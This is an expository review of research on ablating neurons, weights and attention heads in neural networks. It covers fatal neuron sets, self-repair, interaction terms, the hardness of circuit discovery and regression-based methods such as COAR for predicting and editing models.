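In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of neurons whose removal causes a language model to collapse. They use "neuron" to mean any single output of a weight matrix. Most of the neurons they found are outputs of down projections, so masking one removes everything that a whole row of weights adds to the residual stream.

Qin and colleagues add random noise to the model's input 100 times and rank neurons by how much their activations change on average. They then mask neurons in that order, adding one at a time, until perplexity is at least ten times its original value. They tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Their conference slides give the number of neurons needed as 3 to 10, but that range covers only 15 of the models, and the other six needed between 11 and 45. The number did not clearly increase with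 model size, since Qwen2.5-72B needed 3 neurons and Qwen2.5-32B needed 45.

After Qin and colleagues masked neurons in three models of about 70 billion weights each, the models scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking four neurons raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary of some 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,000, so the masked model did worse than uniform guessing because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

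Masking any one of the four neurons raised perplexity to at most 18.5, any two to at most 19.7, and any three to at most 24.9. Masking all four raised it to 1.6 million, whereas adding up the four separate increases would predict about 19.6. The BACKUP network behaves similarly, since either of its two weights can be removed without apparent harm as long as the other remains.

Other ways of ranking neurons did not find these sets. In the three 70-billion-weight models, masking up to 1,000 neurons chosen by activation size or by gradient raised perplexity only modestly. Qin and colleagues also found that masking a few neurons breaks Qwen2.5-1.5B (11 neurons) and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B (4 each). Subramanian and colleagues had removed the largest weights from these three models, or close relatives of them, without effect.

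### Fatal sets chosen by slope and size together

Searches that start from spikes find weights that create unusual activations. Datta and colleagues instead chose weights by their Weight-Adjusted Gradient, which is the negative of the weight times its slope. They zeroed the weights with extreme scores in three models, then tested the models on coding, mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought scores close to zero on most of the datasets. Scores fell much more slowly as weights were zeroed by size alone or by gradient alone. Removing 8,000 weights from Qwen3-4B made it answer a problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. Removing another set chosen by the same criterion left the model fluent but wrong, and it split $20 among three children instead of four. The model still solved the problem when the same number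 of weights was removed by size or by gradient.

The score was better at finding sensitive weights than at predicting what their removal would do. To first order, zeroing a weight with a high positive score should raise the loss, and zeroing one with a strongly negative score should lower it. Yet Datta and colleagues saw collapse when they zeroed weights from either group.

Most of the chosen weights were in the last layers, while most known super weights are in early ones, so the two searches probably find different kinds of weights. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights, after excluding those most important for ordinary questions, and this did little general harm, so the number of weights removed doesn't by itself determine the damage.

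### Models that seem harder to break

Some models break only after far more neurons are removed. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, compared two models that describe images. Masking 4 neurons in the down projections or 5 in the gate projections made LLaVA-1.5 collapse for all ten kinds of object shown in the images. InstructBLIP collapsed only after 1,000 to 14,400 neurons were masked in the down projections, or 1,200 to 10,600 in the gate projections, depending on the kind of object. Masking the same numbers of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect in both models.

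The search method may partly explain that difference. Lu and colleagues ranked neurons by activation size alone in LLaVA, but by activation times gradient in InstructBLIP, and they don't claim to have found the smallest possible sets. InstructBLIP's language model, Vicuna, may well have a much smaller fatal set, because it is a fine-tuned version of Llama and fine-tuning left super weights in place in the models that Yu and colleagues checked.

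There is better evidence that some newer designs depend less on single weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several mixture-of-experts models for super weights. All had activation spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when its candidates were zeroed. Its super weights lie in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

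Wesel suggests that training spreads influence across these models' weights. Each weight in an expert is used for only some tokens, and a penalty discourages the router from overusing any one expert. Qwen3's training applies that penalty across a whole batch of text, while the other models' training applies it within small pieces of a batch, which leaves Qwen3's experts freer to specialise. This explanation fits the results, but testing it properly would require training large models both ways. It also covers only single weights. Su and colleagues severely damaged models from two other mixture-of-experts families, DeepSeek and Mixtral, by removing one or a few whole experts.

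Another design change reduces the need for attention sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the model multiplies an attention head's output by a gate, a number it computes from the current input. A gate near zero removes most of the head's contribution, so the head no longer has to put its attention on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports results for a model with 15 billion weights. With a separate gate for each head, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. With one gate score shared by all heads, activations also shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

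The gate has to respond to the context, since fixed gates removed neither the sinks nor the large activations in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports smaller activations with gating in two other models, with 410 million and about 1 billion weights. If fatal weights have their effect through large activations, gated models should have fewer fatal weights. This is still an inference, because these results describe activations and attention, not the effect of deleting a weight.

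### General collapse and narrow losses

Someone planning an edit can use these findings to make a short list of weights to leave alone. Spikes during a forward pass identify the candidates, and zeroing those weights one at a time and in small groups shows which are dangerous to remove. The zeroing test is necessary because spikes also occur where removal does little harm, as in most of Wesel's models.

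Weights missing from the list aren't necessarily safe to remove. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) zeroed 7,013 singular values of ordinary size in LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, which determine what information attention heads pass on. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 81.2% to 77.9%. Zeroing 98,866 unusually large single weights in the same matrices lowered MMLU accuracy by only 4.8 points. The result shows that serious damage doesn't require removing outliers, although the two cuts aren't equivalent, because zeroing one singular value can alter every weight in its matrix.

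A collapse also reveals little about what a weight does in normal use. A model that can only repeat a word fails at arithmetic, translation and recall alike, so these failures don't show that the missing weight had a specific role in any of those tasks. However, the part of the model that is damaged roughly indicates the kind of failure to expect. When Lu and colleagues masked 17–30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, the model still wrote fluently but its descriptions no longer matched the images.

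Predicting how removing weights will affect a specific behaviour requires evidence about that behaviour. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tried to remove memorised text from Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each weight, they used the intermediate versions to estimate how much its changes from training on the memorised passages had lowered the loss on those passages. They then took the final model and zeroed the weights with the largest estimated contributions.

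The first attempt failed because the highest scores went mostly to the input embeddings, the weights that turn each token into its initial list of numbers. Zeroing those weights damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text as fast as on memorised text. A weight can change a lot while the model learns a passage without being specific to that passage afterwards. With the embeddings excluded, zeroing about 0.002% of Pythia-1B's weights ended exact recall of the sampled passages, while the loss on comparison passages rose by less than 0.1, a perplexity increase of up to about 10%. Zeroing a larger fraction of the weights broke the model in general.

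This effect is much narrower than collapse but broader than the removal of one chosen text. In models of up to 1 billion weights, ablating a single attention head was enough to stop the recall, which suggests that many memorised passages depend on some of the same components. Eichin and colleagues leave open how the ablations affect other predictions.

Exact recall is also easy to break. If a damaged model still got each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce all 32 only about 3% of the time. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, which they attributed to small numerical differences in hardware and software. Zeroing the chosen weights may therefore have erased the passages or only made the model's recall slightly less exact.

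## Why the effects of sets cannot be added up or tested one by one

Removing the members of a set one at a time, or even in smaller groups, may give no indication of what removing the whole set will do, as with the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. There are far too many sets to find all such cases by testing each one.

### Counting the sets

A set of n weights has 2ⁿ subsets. Ten weights have 1,024 subsets, but 100 weights have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to test. Testing only pairs is also impractical, because a model with 7 billion weights has about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ of them. At a million tests per second, that would take about 780,000 years.

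Grouping weights into components makes it feasible to test every small set. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A researcher could test all of these, but not all of the about 2.2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. Testing can stop at pairs or triples only if their effects determine the effects of larger sets, which depends on how the components interact.

### Interaction terms

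Write e(S) for the effect of removing a set S, meaning the output afterwards minus the output before. The interaction of two weights is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave unexplained:

I(i, j) = e(i, j) − e(i) − e(j).

For three weights, the interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pairwise interactions. Written out, this is

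I(i, j, k) = e(i, j, k) − e(i, j) − e(i, k) − e(j, k) + e(i) + e(j) + e(k).

The alternating signs continue for larger sets, a pattern called inclusion and exclusion. For any set T,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) e(A),

where A runs over the subsets of T, |T| is the number of members of T, and the effect of removing nothing is zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this formula for ablations of attention heads. It also works in reverse, since the effect of removing S is exactly the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S. However, there are as many terms as subsets, so the formula saves work only if most of the terms are close to zero.

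The table gives the terms for the three small networks, with (y − 1)² as the loss.

| Network and measure | Effect of each weight alone | Interaction of each pair | Interaction of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP, output | 0 and 0 | −1 | – |
| BACKUP, loss | 0 and 0 | 1 | – |
| CANCELLATION, output | −5 and 5 | 0 | – |
| CANCELLATION, loss | 25 and 25 | −50 | – |
| CHAIN, output | −1 each | 1 | −1 |
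| CHAIN, loss | 1 each | −1 | 1 |

In CANCELLATION, the two weights' effects on the output add exactly, because y = 1 + a + b, but their effects on the loss do not, because squaring the sum of two changes produces a cross term. So two weights may interact under one measure and not under another. This also happens in language models. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 3 logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities), and two ablations each cut the lead by 2 and together cut it by 4. Their effects on the lead add exactly, but the model's answer changes only when both ablations are made.

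Predictions that use only single-weight effects and pairwise interactions can fail on larger versions of BACKUP and CHAIN. If any one of ten weights is enough to keep a neuron inactive, removing nine or fewer has no effect, and only the interaction among all ten is nonzero. In a chain of ten weights, every interaction is either 1 or −1. Removing all ten lowers the output by 1, but adding the ten separate effects to the 45 pairwise interactions predicts a rise of 35.

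### Where interactions come from

Removing several of a layer's output weights changes the residual stream by exactly the sum of the separate changes. Interactions arise when later parts of the network process the stream. A path through two layers multiplies a weight in the first by a weight in the second, as in CHAIN, so removing either weight breaks the path. The product of the gate and up projections in Llama-7B has the same effect.

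Multiplication along a path can create an interaction even when every component responds linearly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a case in which an early component adds some amount to a logit and a later component subtracts 70% of that amount. If the early component adds 1, the result is 0.3. Removing the early component brings the result to 0, an effect of −0.3, because the later component then has nothing to subtract. Removing only the later component raises the result to 1, an effect of 0.7. These two effects add up to 0.4, but removing both components gives 0, an effect of −0.3, so the interaction is −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7.

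Interactions also arise from functions that bend or have a fixed total. The bend in ReLU causes the interaction in BACKUP. Attention causes others because the attention weights for each token must sum to a fixed total, which is why removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B sent more attention to other tokens.

Normalisation makes nearly every component depend on the others. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. If ablating a head changes S to S′, and no other part responds, the logit of the correct token changes by

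(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's own contribution).

Suppose the logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The formula gives a change of 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the logit falls by less than half of the expected 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

### The Hydra effect

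Self-repair occurs when later parts of a network offset an ablation during the same run. Early evidence came from GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. When researchers ablated them, other heads, called backup heads, copied the name instead.

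McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation also deprives later layers of their usual input, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

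McGrath and colleagues traced this result to two responses. A later attention layer increased its contribution, a response they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in that logit. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

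Self-repair was fairly regular for whole layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 23 out of 32, the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. If single heads behaved the same way, we could predict the effect of ablating a head by reducing its direct effect by a fixed fraction.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowered the logit by only 0.2, self-repair was 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the lost direct effect, so the ablation raised the correct token's logit.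 For some heads, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting the effect of ablation.

When a head was ablated, normalisation made up for about 30% of its direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. Part of this compensation depended on which values replaced the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Normalisation amplified what remained on all of those tokens when the replacement values were zeros, on 98.75% when they were means, and on 90.66% when they were resampled.

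Part of the repair also came from individual neurons that had been opposing the head and stopped when it was removed. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But which neurons helped most depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens, so a fixed list of repairing neurons would miss most cases.

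Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair is a by-product of how transformers build up an answer. If several heads can do a task and each acts only when the task is still undone, then a later head will do it when an earlier one is removed. In support of this, the backup heads in GPT-2 small began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads for some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have such backups.

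### Counterweights that are already active

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that ablation reveals an opposing influence that was present all along. They tested four language models on pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal separating "true" from "false". The researchers varied this signal by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between the statements and −1 reverses it. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or direction r supported the right verdict, and they fitted a straight line:

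Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ.

Direction r is a counterweight if its slope γᵣ is negative, meaning that its support for the verdict grows as the signal weakens, and a relay that passes the signal on if γᵣ is positive. Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, predicted the effects at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. At doses below −1, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fit.

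In BACKUP, the effect of removing v also changes linearly with u. If u is reduced to a fraction λ of its trained value, removing v lowers the output by 1 − λ, which is 0 when u is intact, 0.5 when u is halved and 1 when u is gone. A part that seems inactive in the intact network can therefore compensate gradually as another part is weakened, without switching on at a threshold.

The weights partly predict which parts will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the main neuron writes to the stream with the direction each later part reads. Better-aligned parts tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment could help someone choose which pairs to test, but it does not distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The claim of a single mechanism goes further than the evidence, because the study covers only one kind of verdict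 and a known name-copying circuit, and in the verdict task the researchers chose directions for their connection to words about truth.

### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much self-repair remains in larger models. They used name-copying prompts and measured the lead of the correct name over the other one in logits. Their accounting is exact:

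harm = deficit − release − backup response − normalisation.

The deficit is what the ablated heads had contributed. "Copy-suppression" heads normally push down the predicted name, and release is the amount by which this suppression weakens. The backup response covers all other heads and MLP layers. Any term can be negative. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from release and 0.51 from the backup response.

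Pythia models of different sizes repaired the same deficit of 0.5 logits to different degrees. In the model with 410 million weights, repair exceeded the deficit, leaving the correct name 0.05 logits further ahead than before. In the model with 12 billion weights, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained unrepaired. The small model's suppression heads normally reduced the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits, so they had ample room to suppress less, while the large model's reduced it by only 0.2. Other heads also compensated less in the large model.

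So someone who tests an ablation on a small model may underestimate the harm it would do to a large one. The result may not apply to every task, since McGrath and colleagues found strong repair of factual recall when they ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-weight model. But weaker repair would make it easier to predict an ablation's effect from the direct contribution of the removed part, because the two would be closer.

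Self-repair also affects edits that damage a component without removing it. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contributions fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54.

### Finding a backup that looks inactive

Gong and colleagues report that ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small changes the correct name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict. A score based only on single parts of the intact network can miss such backups entirely. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly inactive backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect as a part that does nothing, so no formula using only these numbers can tell the two apart.

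To solve this, they first ablate the name movers. They measure how much each remaining head matters before and after this ablation, and rank the heads by the increase. The change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, from pairs up to the whole set, by the reverse formula above, so the method finds this sum without computing each term. For 141 candidate heads, it takes 284 evaluations: two for each candidate and two shared.

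The ranking scored 0.941 at separating the eight backups from other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score from the intact model alone was 0.665. When Gong and colleagues started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the increase depends on which heads are missing. However, the method needs a good first set of heads to remove, and finding one still requires the original search.

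### Small losses that become large together

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found a strong case of joint damage in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Each had four layers and 20 components, and Ye tested them on longer lists than those in training. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated alone. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

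The joint loss is closer to four times what the individual results predict than to the 14 times that Ye describes. Ye's ratio compares the joint loss with the loss from a single component, but if the effects were additive, the joint loss would be the sum of the separate losses. Ye's counts give an average of 3.5 such attention heads per network, so that sum would be about 11 points.

The networks also differed widely, although they had the same design and task. In one, removing the components separately improved accuracy by half a percentage point on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, removing them separately reduced accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together reduced it by 14, less than twice the average separate loss. An interaction measured in one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to interactions in another.

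### Testing every subset of a small group

Exhaustive tests are possible for small groups. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons for each question, using four language models with between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. With 24 neurons, each question would have needed nearly 17 million tests.

The smallest model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and the summed effects of single neurons predicted the effects of zeroing subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

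The other three models answered questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question, who the main character is, into a run on the full question. This made the models rank the intermediate answer above the right one in 28 of 32 cases, and in most cases a few of the neurons were enough.

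Additive predictions still worked fairly well, with R² between 0.84 and 0.90. On average, a subset's effect was about 20% smaller than the sum of its members' effects, yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed an interaction above Yavuz's threshold, which was at least 5% of the full effect. Both can be true because many small interactions can add up. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so an average interaction of about 0.4% of the full effect would produce a shortfall of about 20%.

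In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, with the right answer leading by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit threshold after seeing some of the results.

The good additive fits are encouraging, but they don't show that neurons in general behave additively. Yavuz chose neurons partly because they had strong effects on their own and partly because they ranked highly on a gradient estimate. Neither criterion would reliably find neurons like the weights in BACKUP, which matter only together. Yavuz also changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, while an edit to the weights affects every token.

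### Which searches are provably hard

Many researchers search for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) counted the circuits in very small networks trained to compute logic functions. Even these networks had so many possible circuits that they had to skip any that kept 70% or more of the components. Yavuz notes that they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour.

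*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the difficulty of such searches grows in multi-layer perceptrons. These networks consist only of layers of neurons and resemble the feed-forward blocks of transformers. In the table, a limit such as k is part of the question, and removing a neuron means setting it to zero.

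| Question | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can k neurons or fewer reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing k neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activations of k neurons or fewer from another input also bring over its output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do k neurons or fewer include a member of every circuit that reproduces the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
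| Does the output survive every removal of up to k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one known neuron that it can't lose? | Fast | Open |

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Proposed answers to the NP-complete questions are easy to check, because one run shows whether removing a given set of neurons changes the output for a given input. For the coNP-complete question, a "no" answer is easy to check, because one harmful set proves that the output isn't safe. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because checking a proposed circuit means considering every possible input.

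The ablation question stays computationally hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs and small weights, and the set to remove is small. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, fast methods for finding the smallest reproducing circuit or the smallest damaging ablation can't guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is proportionally as close to the smallest as desired. Under the same assumptions, fast randomized methods can't give the right answer with high probability.

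The last question in the table is easier because it requires only a working circuit with one neuron that it can't lose, even if many of the others are unnecessary. We can find one by putting the neurons in any order and removing them from the front. The full network gives the right output and we assume the empty network does not, so the output must fail somewhere along the order. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range where a failure must lie finds a neuron whose removal causes one, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit.

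*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that a stronger-looking guarantee, that no single remaining part can be removed, can also be misleading. A common method removes one part at a time until every remaining part seems essential. The number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of parts. In the paper's example, three parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one part gives the wrong output for some inputs, so each copy of x₁ looks essential, as in CANCELLATION, but removing both leaves the output correct. Guaranteeing that no group of parts can be removed would rule this out, but a circuit can meet that condition and still be larger than another circuit that works.

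### What hardness leaves possible

Hardness proofs concern methods that must work for every network, including networks built to be difficult, so they don't show that a search will fail on a particular trained model. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete questions can be translated into SAT, a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well. The question about surviving removals also becomes manageable if the group of neurons is small, because the exponential part of the work depends on the size of the group and not on the size of the whole network. A group of 20 has about a million subsets. But Adolfi and colleagues see little evidence so far that trained networks have structure that makes the general searches easy.

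Practical searches have had mixed results. Li and Subramani used two fast approximations to look for the circuit of heads and MLP blocks behind each of six tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in the two circuits combined. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, and ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own.

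Different circuits can do the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 searches in five Pythia models on a task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They grouped the tokens by how common they were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed, but connections found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most of the token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to redundant pathways, which let a search discard one route and keep another. Removing a circuit that can do a task therefore may not stop the model from doing it, because another route may remain.

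Predicting the effect of a chosen set is a different problem from finding the smallest set with a given effect. One run measures the chosen set's effect on a given input, and a forecast may be useful even if it is close only for most sets. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximating the network's output to future work, so their proofs don't rule out methods that learn to make such forecasts from a sample of ablations.

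## Estimating the effects of sets from a sample of ablations

Testing thousands of randomly chosen sets of components is practical even in a large network, and a formula fitted to the results can predict the effects of other sets. The simplest such formula gives each component one number and adds the numbers up. Although it has no terms for interactions, it predicts the effects of large random sets better than adding up the effects of single ablations.

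### COAR, step by step

Shah and colleagues used this formula in a method called COAR (component attribution via regression), which explains the network's output on one input at a time.

1. Choose the components, a way of ablating them and an output to predict. For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues set weights to zero and predicted the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The network classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive.
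2. Draw many random sets, all containing the same share of the components, such as 5%.
3. Ablate each set, run the network on the input and record the margin.
4. Fit a linear regression to these results. It finds a constant b and a coefficient wᵢ for each component that make the squared errors of the prediction as small as possible.
5. Predict the margin for a new set S by adding b to the coefficients of the components left in place:

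predicted margin = b + Σ wᵢ, over every component i outside S.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on three networks. For a ResNet-18 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, they removed 10% of the 2,306 convolutional filters at a time and recorded the results for 50,000 sets. For a ResNet-50 trained on the larger ImageNet collection, they removed 5% of the 22,720 filters at a time, for 100,000 sets. For a vision transformer also trained on ImageNet, they treated 82,944 rows of weight matrices as the components and removed 5% of them at a time, for 200,000 sets.

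They then drew new random sets and compared the predicted margins with the measured ones. The table gives the correlation between the two, averaged over test images. In the first row for each network, the share of components removed is the same as in the fitting.

| Network | Share removed | Gradient × weight | Single ablations added up | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
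| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 5% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.65 means the predictions account for about 42% (0.65 squared) of the variation between sets, compared with about 12% for single ablations. Shah and colleagues describe the decline for larger sets as graceful. That fits ResNet-18, where the correlation falls from 0.74 to 0.68, but for ResNet-50 it falls by about a quarter when the removed share doubles.

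COAR also worked on language models. For GPT-2 on short children's stories, with 64,512 rows of weights as components, the correlation was 0.85 when 2.5% of the components were ablated and 0.89 when 1% were. For Microsoft's Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions, it was 0.66 in both cases.

Most of the computation goes into running the model, once per input for each recorded set. Using a fifth of the sets lowered the correlation on ResNet-18 only from about 0.70 to 0.65. On ResNet-50, a fifth is 20,000 sets, fewer than the 22,720 runs needed to ablate each filter individually, and COAR still made better predictions than the individual ablations did.

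### Why single ablations predict sets worse

Ablating a single component gives the exact effect of removing it from the intact network. The effect of removing a filter may be quite different when 1,135 others are also missing, as is the case when 5% of ResNet-50's filters are ablated. The regression estimates a component's average effect under those conditions.

The difference comes from interactions. Suppose each component is missing with probability α, independently of the others. With unlimited data, the regression's estimate of the effect of removing component i is

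e(i) + α Σ I(i, j) + α² Σ I(i, j, k) + …,

where the sums run over the interactions of all pairs and triples that contain i. The single ablation measures only the first term. Say that removing a filter lowers the margin by 0.001, and that its interactions with the other 22,719 filters average −0.000001. At α = 0.05 those tiny interactions add up to about −0.0011, which more than doubles the filter's effect.

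The BACKUP network, where either of two weights is enough to keep the output at 1, shows both the benefit and the drawback. The last two columns give the predictions of regressions fitted to samples in which each weight is ablated half the time or a tenth of the time.

| Weights removed | True output | Single ablations | Regression, α = 0.5 | Regression, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
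| u | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| u and v | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The regression splits the joint effect between the two weights, so it predicts part of the effect of ablating both but is wrong about the effect of ablating either one alone. At α = 0.1 it predicts only a small part of the joint effect, because both weights are ablated in only 1% of the runs.

It therefore helps to fit the regression on sets about as large as the planned edit. For ResNet-50, coefficients fitted with 5% of the filters missing did better on small test sets, and those fitted with 10% missing did better on large ones. The share of filters removed can't be very large, though, because little can be learned about the original network from a badly damaged one. Removing 15% of the filters sharply reduced the accuracy of the ResNets. Halving activations instead of zeroing them avoids some of this damage. When Shah and colleagues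 did this in ResNet-18, the average correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares between 1% and 40%, and the resulting coefficients also predicted the effects of zeroing.

### From coefficients to edits

The same coefficients can suggest which components to remove. In COAR-Edit, Shah and colleagues first compute coefficients for some target images, whose classification they want to change, and for some reference images, whose classification should stay the same. They then score each component with a t-statistic:

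τ = (mean on targets − mean on references) / √(variance on targets / number of targets + variance on references / number of references).

The numerator measures how much more the component helps the targets than the references. Dividing by the square root favours components whose effect is consistent from image to image. Removing the components with the highest scores should lower the targets' margins, and removing those with the most negative scores should raise them.

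Shah and colleagues used 10 images of chain-link fences and 50 random images to choose which filters to zero in ResNet-50 to lower its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence". Zeroing 8 of the 22,720 filters cut accuracy on fences from 66% to 20%, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. The edit also lowered accuracy on sketches of fences, although the images used to choose the filters came from the ordinary collection.

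Other edits improved behaviour. A classifier of celebrity photographs had learned to associate blond hair with women and classified only 47% of blond men correctly. Zeroing 26 filters raised this to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5 percentage points. The model CLIP misclassified household objects when words such as "taxi" appeared on the image. Removing 300 rows, chosen using images with artificially added words, raised accuracy on photographs with real written labels from 54% to 86%.

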